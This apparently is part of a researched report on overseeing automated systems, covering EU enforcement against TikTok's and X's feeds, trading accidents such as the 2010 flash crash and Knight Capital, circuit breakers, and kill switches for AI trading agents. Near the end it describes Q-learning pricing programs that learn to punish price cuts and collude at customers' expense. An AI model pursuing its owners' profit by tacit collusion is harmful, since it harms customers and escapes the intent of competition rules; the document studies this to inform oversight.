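None of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned its chatbot Grok, according to the jurist Suzanne Vergnolle in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". People used Grok to generate at least 23,000 sexualized images of children in late 2025 and early 2026, according to an estimate she cites.

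Vergnolle argues that the law required X to assess Grok because Grok is part of X's service or closely related to it. Grok's omission also matters for the feed, because X's 2025 ranking code could attach Grok's labels to posts. A company that can choose which parts of its system to examine may leave the part that most needs attention out of its report.

A company that identifies a risk won't necessarily reduce it. Meta identified scam advertisements as a risk, but the problem stayed largely the same through its first four annual reports, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can still contest this finding.

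### The case against TikTok's ranker

The November case against TikTok goes furthest toward changing how a feed ranks content. The European Commission objects that the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it calls the resulting run of similar videos a "rabbit hole". Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials believed this was the first enforcement action anywhere against a major platform's engagement-based ranking.

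The investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. A video about what somebody eats in a day, for example, may be harmless on its own but harmful as one of hundreds in a row. Removing individual posts can't solve this kind of problem, because the harm comes from the ranking.

The Commission also judged TikTok's existing remedies ineffective. It said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, that TikTok's methods for varying the videos don't work, and that the "Not interested" button stops having an effect after a while. Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the button kept working for most accounts. The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, which makes it hard for outsiders to explain the difference.

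As a remedy, the Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time. This would come close to resetting the ranker's goal. Milli and colleagues' results suggest that it might also make political feeds more one-sided.

TikTok evidently has some ability to reduce repetition already. Martin describes a Bloomberg report on TikTok's internal review of the case of a 16-year-old boy who took his own life in 2022 after watching a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. It is unknown whether those changes would have helped him, but TikTok's ability to apply them to the other 90% of users shows that it still controls its ranker.

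The TikTok case also shows that regulators can observe a ranker without its code. The investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. One official said they had enough information without the exact algorithm. But building the tools took two and a half years, and regulators are slow at every stage. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and issued the findings on scam advertisements in December 2026. X can change its weights in far less time, so a decision may concern a ranker that the company has already replaced.

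The Commission has the legal power to impose large fines. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, so a 6% fine would be about $11 billion. The Commission may not impose anything close to this, however. Vergnolle notes that it faces intense pressure from the US government to enforce the law less strictly. If that pressure deters it from imposing large fines, its power to do so gives it little control over what the feed does.

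In September 2026 the Commission also proposed a more general rule, the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. It would change the ranking goal for children on every large platform at once, without requiring regulators to prove harm in each case. But it is still a proposal, and a company might comply by adding one minor signal to a score that continues to depend mostly on engagement.

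### The settlement in Alabama

Alabama sued TikTok in 2025 over harm to young people, and the two sides settled in September 2026, just before the trial. TikTok agreed to pay at least $100 million and to give teenagers in the state the option of a feed that isn't personalized, according to CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns*. Mallon (2026), in *Alabama teens getting their own version of TikTok under sweeping $100M deal*, instead describes an end to the customized "For You" page for these users.

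An option would leave the personalized feed in place for every teenager who never opens the settings, while a ban would change the ranking for all teenagers. The settlement also includes a two-hour daily limit and a ban on use between midnight and 6 a.m., which restrict viewing time but don't affect how TikTok chooses the videos. European officials told reporters that the agreement does not go as deep into the recommendation system as their own case. Still, the settlement shows that a court case can lead a platform to offer a different feed within about a year or two, though only to teenagers in one state.

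## What happened when trading programs outran their supervisors, and which brakes worked?

A faulty trading program leaves people much less time to act than a social media feed, which regulators can spend two years examining. In 2010 the US stock market collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. In 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program ran out of control for 45 minutes. In 2022 a Citigroup trader in London accidentally sold $1.4 billion of European shares in less than 15 minutes. In each case people lost control of a system for minutes and then regained it. Where firms or exchanges had installed automatic limits, those limits did more to contain the damage than human supervisors, who usually noticed too late.

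### How the programs trade

An execution algorithm is a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them to the market by rule. A fund that offered a million shares all at once would push the price down before it had sold many of them, so it spreads the sale out. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) gives the formulas for three common rules. If *Q* is the size of the whole order, the program sells the following amount each minute:

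- Time-weighted: *Q*/*H*, where *H* is the number of minutes allowed for the sale.
- Volume-weighted: *Q* × (usual market volume in that minute ÷ usual volume over the whole period).
- Percentage of volume: *ρ* × *V*, where *V* is the volume that actually trades and *ρ* is a fixed share of it.

Suppose a fund wants to sell 60,000 shares in an hour. A time-weighted program sells 1,000 every minute. A volume-weighted program sells 1,800 in a minute that usually sees 3% of the hour's trading. A percentage-of-volume program set to 10% sells 1,000 shares if 10,000 are traded, and 5,000 if 50,000 are. The first two follow a timetable fixed in advance, but the third sells faster when trading volume rises.

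Automated market makers continually offer to buy a share at one price, such as $10.00, and to sell it at a slightly higher one, such as $10.01, and they earn the difference. This lets other people trade without waiting for someone who wants the opposite trade. Market makers can lose money if the price falls while they are holding shares, so their programs keep few of them and change prices constantly. Specialist trading firms have largely displaced banks in this role on stock exchanges, according to *Frenemies at the gates* (Jackson, 2026), a speech by an official of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's banking supervisor. The largest of these firms now earn as much from trading as the major investment banks.

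Programs traded 92% of US stock volume in 2019, according to a figure cited in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025). The share is unlikely to have fallen since, because specialist trading firms have grown so much. But it includes orders from fund managers who chose what to sell and left only the timing to an algorithm, so it overstates how many investment decisions people have handed over to programs.

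### The crash of 6 May 2010

The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account of the "flash crash", *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, in September 2010. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote the report's main findings at length in *The Flash Crash*.

Markets were already volatile that afternoon, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, to protect the shares it held against further losses. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used an execution algorithm set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went through.

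This rule creates a loop, because the program's selling adds to the volume, and the program sells more when volume rises. On its own, the loop is weak. If other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute and the program sells 900, the volume rises to 10,900, so the program sells 981 in the next minute. Its sales level off at about 989 a minute, only a tenth more than in the first minute.

The loop becomes much stronger if the buyers quickly sell the contracts on. If each contract the program sells changes hands five more times within the minute, the program's sales level off at about 1,960 a minute, roughly double. If each changes hands eleven more times, the program sells faster every minute until it has finished the order.

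High-frequency trading firms, whose software can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, did much of this reselling. The brokerage Themis Trading calls it "hot potato volume" and cites the official report's finding that these firms traded 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, about a third of the total. The program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and the futures price fell 5.1% in 13 minutes.

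The loop was probably weaker in practice than the 9% rule suggests. The Themis figures imply that about 420,000 contracts changed hands in the few minutes before 2:45 alone. The program's 35,000 sales over the whole 13 minutes were only about 8% of that, so the program must have fallen short of its target.

Even so, the program sold far faster than a person probably would have. It finished in about 20 minutes. According to the official report, the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. The company had chosen the rule itself and could presumably have cancelled the order, so it had kept the formal power to take the decision back. But it had removed the instructions on price and time, which would have slowed the sale without anyone having to step in.

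### How a five-second pause ended the fall in the futures

By 2:45:28 p.m., buyers' standing orders for the futures had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. In about half a second, sales of 1,100 contracts lowered the price, which was above 1,000 points, by 12.75 points, according to the exchange's owner, CME Group. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points.

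This set off the exchange's "stop logic", an automatic brake designed to prevent cascades of stop-loss orders. Many investors leave these orders, which tell their broker to sell if the price falls to a certain level. When buyers are scarce, one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The exchange's software checks whether the waiting stop-loss orders would carry the price too far, and if so it pauses trading. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, according to IFM (2011), a financial education institute.

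The pause lasted five seconds. Buyers returned, the price stabilized when trading resumed, and over the next 23 minutes it rose 6.4%.

The program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell at the time of the pause, more than half the order, and it sold them within minutes after trading resumed, while the price mostly rose. Before the pause, the price had collapsed as the same program sold heavily. The main difference afterward was that buyers had returned, which the pause was designed to achieve.

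Share trading had no common brake of this kind, and some individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these were small investors' orders. Some shares sold for a penny because market makers had left token offers at extreme prices they never expected anyone to accept. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

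CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery and urges regulators to require something similar in other markets. It has an obvious interest in praising its own safeguard, and nobody can test what would have happened without it. But the timing is consistent with CME's claim, and Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend short pauses, followed by an auction to restart trading.

### The argument about the cause

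According to the official report, a large automated sale, other firms' algorithms and some obscure ways of placing orders together produced the crash. CME Group disputed the emphasis on the sale. In a response quoted on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said the 75,000 contracts sold were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. It also said they were a legitimate hedge, placed after market sentiment had already turned.

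The order's share of the day's volume is a poor measure of its effect. That volume, 5.7 million contracts, counts a contract each time it changes hands, so fast traders who pass the same contracts back and forth inflate it. The fund company wanted to sell 75,000 contracts without buying them back, so someone had to be willing to keep them. No other trader in these futures had changed its position by as much in one day so far that year.

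Themis Trading blamed the high-frequency firms, saying that their rapid reselling made the program speed up and then spread to the stock market. Kirilenko and colleagues tested the role of these firms using trading records from 3 to 6 May that identified the account behind every trade. They concluded that the firms made the crash worse but did not cause it.

The mechanism they describe works in milliseconds. Suppose buyers at the best price want only 100 more contracts. A fast program detects that the price is about to drop, sells to those last buyers, and posts its own orders at the next price down. On a calm day this only speeds up a price change slightly. When prices are falling, it takes the remaining buyers away from slower traders who also need to sell. In the records, high-frequency firms were much more likely than ordinary market makers to take the last 100 contracts before a price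 moved. Ordinary market makers tended to be on the losing side of the move, which gives them a reason to hold less and so to absorb less in a crisis.

The official report and the study are less independent than they look. The official account of what triggered the crash relies partly on an early version of the study, and everyone who wrote the study had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors. Other researchers can't easily check the results, because the CFTC closed academic access to the data after the team published its first findings. The closure also kept Kirilenko and colleagues from measuring how much the fast firms' behavior costs market makers.

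US prosecutors later blamed the crash partly on Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. In 2015 they charged him with using a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which made the market look weaker than it was. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and "spoofing", the name for this kind of deception. But he had used the same method on many other days without a crash.

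These accounts are mostly compatible. A large order, a rule that ignored price, fast reselling and fake orders could each have made the others more damaging, and the crash might not have happened if any one had been missing. Once it had begun, none of the firms involved could have stopped it alone, but the exchange's software stopped it faster than a person could have decided to.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

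Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost control of one of its programs, as the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes.

The program, a router called SMARS, took customers' large "parent" orders and sent them to exchanges as smaller "child" orders. Part of its code, known as Power Peg, had gone unused since 2003 but remained on Knight's servers. Power Peg originally included a counter that stopped it from sending more child orders once it had filled the parent. In 2005 Knight's engineers moved that counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

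In late July 2012, Knight Capital installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on 1 August. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, an old trading function. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, they activated Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop.

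Knight's customers had placed 212 small orders. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned them into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, involving 397 million shares. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million. The program also distorted prices for everyone else. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

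The staff had several chances to notice the problem. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and people generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account used for trades that the system couldn't match to an order. The account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring screen showed positions without their limits, gave no automatic warnings, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

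When the technology team realized something was wrong, it tried to fix the router without disconnecting it from the market. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, so orders on those servers also activated Power Peg, which made the problem worse.

Everyone at Knight wanted the trading to stop, and Knight owned the servers, the code and the connections to the exchanges, yet the trading continued for 45 minutes. Disconnecting the router would have ended it, but Knight had no procedure for when its technicians should do that. They looked for the cause while losses grew by an average of about $10 million a minute.

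One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that exceeded their loss limits, but the firm had not installed anything similar on the router. The suspicious account had a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the controls on sending orders. If it had been, trading could have stopped at about one three-thousandth of the position Knight eventually built up, though such a tight limit might also have interrupted legitimate business on other days.

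A US rule adopted in 2010 already required brokers to have controls to prevent mistaken orders and orders above a set amount of capital, and required the chief executive to certify those controls every year. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and judged them adequate without considering whether SMARS could malfunction. Because of a drafting error, the certificate that Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012 didn't state that the controls met the rule. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in an accident with test data in October 2011, but fixed only the specific fault behind it. The firm paid a $12 million penalty in 2013, as recorded in NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. By then it had merged with a competitor.

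### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

The trading program at Citigroup worked as designed. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars, so the system created a basket worth $444 billion.

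The trader checked the total, but in a field that was wrong. A data feed was down, so the software used a unit price of −1 and displayed a value of −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

A pop-up box then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Some referred to "hard blocks", which no trader could override, but most referred to "soft blocks", which the trader could dismiss all at once. The trader dismissed them, then clicked "OK" on a final box that gave the remaining value as about $196 billion. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, may have played a part, but the box's design also made the warnings easy to ignore.

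The automatic controls removed most of the basket in stages:

| Stage | Orders still active | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| After the hard blocks | 291 | $196 billion |
| After the trading system rejected seven orders | 284 | $189 billion |
| After automatic suspensions during trading | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The controls blocked or suspended about 94% of the basket by value, but the remaining orders were still worth more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell. The seven rejections were partly luck, because they resulted from missing data and markets closed for the holiday.

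The choice of execution algorithm limited the damage. The trader had picked a volume-weighted program, which was set to spread the sale over the rest of the day. By the time the trader cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after placing it, the program had sold $1.4 billion. A program set to sell as fast as possible could have sold much more. Even so, an index of shares in continental Europe fell about 4% within five minutes of the start of the sale, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

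Two teams were supposed to be monitoring the trades. The first was filling in for the usual team, which was on leave. It received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and passed none of them on. When prices fell, it phoned around and read the news to find out why, not realizing that its own firm was selling. The second, a risk team, had software that filtered out 226 of the 234 notices of suspended orders, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). The risk team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

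The trader found the mistake after a separate risk screen showed, at 9:07 a.m., a large and growing position in the wrong direction. It took the trader several attempts to cancel the order, which finally happened at 9:10:30. The trader had caused the problem and restored control before anyone assigned to do so, because only the trader could connect the alarming number to its source.

Citigroup's New York office had installed a hard block on the total value of a basket in 2013, nine years before the accident. The same block in London would have stopped the whole order, and Citigroup added one there within two weeks of the accident. The two UK regulators fined the firm about £62 million in total. The Prudential Regulation Authority considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls since 2018 and the firm's own auditors had also found weaknesses.

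### Limits that act before a trade

At both Knight and Citigroup, the most useful brake was a check on orders before they reached the market, or would have been if the firm had installed it. Citigroup's hard blocks immediately stopped $248 billion of orders, but the trader overrode all of the soft blocks, so they stopped nothing. A limit that a hurried person can dismiss with one click informs them but does little to prevent their mistakes.

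Jackson explains why checks after a trade can't fully replace these limits. Trades now take microseconds or even nanoseconds, but collecting reports of them from different exchanges takes seconds, or tens of seconds when markets are busy, and a person may take minutes to respond to an alert. At the speed of Knight's router, a one-minute delay would allow almost 90,000 more trades, so these checks fail the test of speed and force.

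Pre-trade limits also have weaknesses, because somebody has to choose the thresholds and they go out of date. One Citigroup control suspended an order when the share price moved too far from its starting point. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the accident two years later. The 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders. Citigroup also had a $2 billion limit on each stock in a basket. Its managers could have changed either number at any time, but the bank didn't cut the second limit to $250 million until three days after the accident.

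Specialist trading firms often connect directly to exchanges while relying on a bank to guarantee their trades, so their orders bypass the bank's own checks. The bank can set limits at each exchange, but according to Jackson, banks often set them high so that clients can trade freely, and limits at different exchanges can add up to more risk than the bank wants to take.

Supervisors also differ in how they enforce the rules. In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, issued a non-binding briefing on algorithmic trading because national authorities had diverged on matters such as pre-trade controls and testing.

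### Why a kill switch can come too late

A kill switch cancels a program's orders and stops it from sending more. Jackson compares it to the stopcock that cuts off the water when a pipe bursts at home. If the burst pipe is in the upstairs neighbor's home, you have to knock and hope that someone is in. A bank is in a similar position when a client connects directly to an exchange. It must contact the client, and perhaps operate separate switches at several exchanges, while it remains responsible for settling the trades.

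A firm with its own kill switch still has to notice the fault before it can use it. Knight's staff had no clear instruction to disconnect and took 45 minutes to do so. Citigroup's trader successfully cancelled about three and a half minutes after the first sign of trouble. Kill switches are therefore most useful as a second line of defense, for faults that get past the automatic limits and last long enough for someone to respond.

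Jackson considers a runaway program at one of the specialist firms unlikely, because these firms are regulated, skilled and able to build their own strong controls. She adds that signals between trading centers already travel at close to the speed of light, so trading can't get much faster and banks now have a chance to catch up. But this limit on how fast orders travel doesn't shorten the time a person needs to work out which program is at fault and decide to stop it.

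### Price bands and market-wide halts

Firms' own controls can't stop a crash that results from many firms trading at once. To stop such crashes, exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when prices move too far.

After the flash crash, US exchanges introduced price bands for individual stocks. During the main part of the day, shares in most large companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the past five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The bands should prevent sales at a penny, like those of May 2010, for a share that was worth $40 a moment earlier.

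The hardest test of the bands came on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower after Chinese shares plunged. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 stocks and exchange-traded products, many of them funds that hold a basket of shares. The price of such a fund normally stays close to the value of its holdings, because when the fund is cheaper than its shares, traders buy the fund and sell the shares. With so many halts, traders could not be sure what the holdings were worth or whether they could complete both sides of the trade. Some held off trading, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

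Each band worked as intended for its own stock, but together the halts interfered with the trading that keeps prices consistent. Brakes designed one at a time can cause trouble when many of them act together. The bands probably still prevented worse prices that morning, and the exchanges later changed how a stock reopens after a halt.

A market-wide circuit breaker avoids this by stopping all trading. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The index triggered the 7% halt four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as investors took in the scale of the pandemic. Trading restarted normally each time, and the index never reached the 13% threshold. It still closed lower on all four days, losing 12% on the 16th.

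This result is less impressive than that of the five-second pause in 2010, but the two falls had different causes. In 2010 buyers had briefly withdrawn for reasons that had little to do with the value of American companies, so a few seconds were enough to bring them back. In 2020 the companies were worth less. A halt gives people time to think and to find the money for their obligations, but it can't undo bad news, so whether prices recovered is a poor test of whether it worked.

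Critics of circuit breakers worry about a "magnet effect". If traders see that a halt is close, they may rush to sell while they still can, which pushes the price to the threshold sooner. The best-known example is China in January 2016. A new rule there paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 and 7 January the market fell 5%, paused, and reached 7% within minutes of reopening. The authorities suspended the rule after four days of trading.

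The Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first pause had good reason to sell quickly. The American ones are six points apart, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms that studied the March 2020 halts concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm. The group was partly judging its own system, and Chinese shares might have fallen just as far without the rule. But both cases suggest that the distance between thresholds matters, and that a long closure is more likely to start a rush to sell than a short pause. The 2010 futures halt followed a drop that lasted half a second, which left people no time to rush to sell.

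### Switches for AI traders

Existing brakes were built for programs that follow fixed rules or fairly narrow models. The Bank of England is now studying what markets would need if firms let more general AI agents devise and carry out their own trading strategies. In April 2026 the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said it was using simulations to test the risks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

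That June, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), said in *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that AI trading agents could herd, with many responding to the same event in the same way and making a fall in prices steeper. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

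One question under study is whether markets need "guardrails", similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The Bank has not proposed a rule. Breeden also asks whether the agents' own goals could include public aims such as stability, which would address the agents' alignment as well as the speed of the response. She thinks relying on a human to approve everything an agent does is unrealistic, and the response times at Knight and Citigroup support her view.

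An off switch for AI traders would be harder to design than one for a single faulty router. Someone would have to decide in advance which programs count as AI agents and which trading patterns show that they are malfunctioning, which is difficult because traders reacting sensibly to terrible news may also all sell at once. If the agents were the main market makers, switching them off while trading continued would remove the buyers along with the sellers. Halting the whole market would avoid that problem, but to restart it, people would need either confidence that the agents would behave differently or enough human traders to manage without them.

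## Can competing trading programs produce outcomes that nobody chose?

Circuit breakers and kill switches deal with programs that malfunction and prices that collapse. But trading programs can also produce a bad result even when each one does what its owner wants. Economists have studied two ways this can happen. First, fast trading firms spend heavily on a race for speed that none can leave without losing out to rivals, and investors pay for it. Second, programs that learn by trial and error can settle on prices that favor their owners, although nobody told them to cooperate.

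### How fast traders pick off a stale price

Suppose a market maker in London is offering to sell shares of an S&P 500 fund for $100.00 each when the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago. Each share is now worth $100.05. The market maker's program sends a message to cancel the old offer, while other firms' programs send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's message arrives first, the market maker loses five cents a share. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage.

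All the firms in this race see the same futures price, so none has secret information. A market maker can still lose money even if it is as fast as the others. If five equally fast firms, including the market maker, react at once, the market maker has only a one in five chance of reaching the exchange first. Market makers cover such losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive for everyone.

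### Why no firm can slow down alone

Suppose two firms compete in races worth $10 million a year, and the fastest equipment costs $4 million a year. If the firms are equally fast, they split the winnings. If only one buys the equipment, it wins every race. The table shows what each firm has left after paying for equipment.

| | Firm B stays slow | Firm B buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A stays slow** | A: $5m, B: $5m | A: $0, B: $6m |
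| **Firm A buys speed** | A: $6m, B: $0 | A: $1m, B: $1m |

Whatever B does, A is $1 million better off buying the equipment, and the same is true for B. So both buy it, and each ends up with $1 million instead of $5 million. If they agreed to stay slow, each could gain $1 million by secretly breaking the agreement.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame the exchanges' rules for it in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. An earlier version of the paper describes the dilemma as "built directly into the market design", because an exchange that processes orders one at a time rewards a firm for being even slightly faster than its rivals. Each firm can switch its program off at any time, but it would then lose business to the others. This is a small example of the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues expect to push people out of decisions.

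### What the races cost

Ordinary market data can't show these races because they leave out orders that arrive too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used data that the UK's financial regulator had obtained from the London Stock Exchange. The data contained every message to and from the exchange, about 2.2 billion in total, over 43 trading days in the late summer and autumn of 2015, including notices to firms that they were too late. The researchers counted a race when at least two traders went after the same share at the same price at almost the same moment, and some succeeded while others failed.

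The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the UK's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after a competitor's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers put it ahead. Races accounted for 22% of all trading in these shares, and six firms won 82% of the races.

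The average race was worth only about £2. Spread over all trading, the races cost about £4.20 for every £100,000 traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that getting rid of them would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. They put the total cost of the races at about £60 million a year in the UK and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

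The global figure is the least certain, because it assumes that other markets resemble London in 2015. Budish helped devise one of the proposed remedies, so he isn't a neutral party. But the direct measurements leave little doubt that the races are frequent. Small savers will hardly notice the cost, though large investors may.

### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Although no trading firm can end the race alone, an exchange can change its rules. Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fills them all at a single price. Being 10 millionths of a second faster would help only if the news broke in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, which make up one ten-thousandth of the time. Otherwise the rivals' orders would be in the same auction, and the best price would win.

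Taiwan's stock exchange made the opposite change in March 2020, when it replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared its 100 largest stocks with similar ones in South Korea. After the switch, market makers lost 36% more from trading just before prices moved against them. The overall cost of trading rose by only about 5%, because market makers' other costs or their profits fell. In less frequently traded stocks, the two effects canceled out.

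This supports the theory, but the pandemic began at about the same time, and a comparison with Korea can only partly correct for that. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) gives a much more favorable account of the same switch, with narrower price gaps and more than twice as many shares on offer, whereas Indriawan and colleagues found slightly fewer shares on offer. Citadel Securities is a leading high-frequency trader and has an obvious interest in continuous trading.

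A speed bump is a milder remedy that briefly delays some or all orders. In 2019 the German exchange Eurex introduced a three-millisecond delay for orders that would trigger an immediate trade in French stock options, which gave market makers time to update their prices. Le Moign (2024) found in *Securing Passive Liquidity* that the gap between quoted buying and selling prices narrowed by about 16%, but the gap that traders actually paid narrowed by less than 1%. Fast traders seemed to become less active on Eurex and more active on its competitor Euronext. Eurex was evidently satisfied, since by 2022 it had extended the delay to all its stock and index options.

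A Canadian exchange, TSX Alpha, had less clear results with a random delay that traders could avoid by paying more and placing large enough orders. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2016) concluded that the delay raised trading costs across the whole market. Markets Media reports that other researchers, using detailed regulatory data, found no evidence of this. A delay also doesn't end the race, because the first order to get through it still wins. Le Moign cites a theoretical model in which delaying only the snipers cuts spending on speed by about 20%, while delaying everyone equally doesn't reduce it.

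The American exchange IEX has the best-known speed bump, which delays orders by 350 millionths of a second. Its software also detects when prices on different exchanges don't match and updates traders' prices on IEX, often before the snipers' orders get through, as Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel's Petition Against IEX Options* explains. Citadel Securities went to court to stop IEX from extending this approach to options. It lost in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026), and IEX's options exchange opened that October.

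People can therefore still influence the speed race, but only by changing an exchange's rules. Exchanges have little incentive to change them. Trading volume rose in Taiwan after the switch to continuous trading, and Indriawan and colleagues point out that exchanges earn more when volume is higher. After ten years, IEX handles only a little over 4% of US share trading, according to OCC (2026), the clearing house for IEX's new options exchange.

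### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

Firms collude when they cooperate to keep prices above the competitive level. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed in simulations that pricing programs can learn to do this without any communication. Two firms sold competing products, and each let a program set its price. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning from rewards, which works as follows:

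1. Each program keeps a table. Every row stands for a pair of prices the two firms might have charged in the last round, and every column for a price the program could charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells.
2. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation.
3. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random. It does this all the time at first and almost never by the end.
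4. After each round, the program updates the cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next row)

Here α is the weight given to new experience, and δ is how much the next round counts compared with this one. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95.

The δ term lets the program take its rival's reaction into account. Suppose both firms charge a high price and earn 0.30 a round. If that continues, it is worth 0.30 ÷ 0.05 = 6.0 in total. A program that undercuts its rival earns 0.40 in this round, but the rival then lowers its own price, and the best estimate of what the program can earn from then on is only 5.6. Undercutting is worth 0.40 + 0.95 × 5.6, or about 5.7, so the program learns to keep its price high.

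Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale where 0% is the profit under ordinary competition and 100% is the profit of a monopoly. The programs reached between 70% and 90%, depending on their learning settings.

To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its price too, typically from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish a rival, charged close to the competitive price. So the programs kept prices high because they had learned to punish price cuts, not because they had failed to learn to compete.

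Both firms in the simulation asked their programs for long-run profit, though neither asked for collusion. The programs earned that profit at the customers' expense.

### Collusion between trading programs

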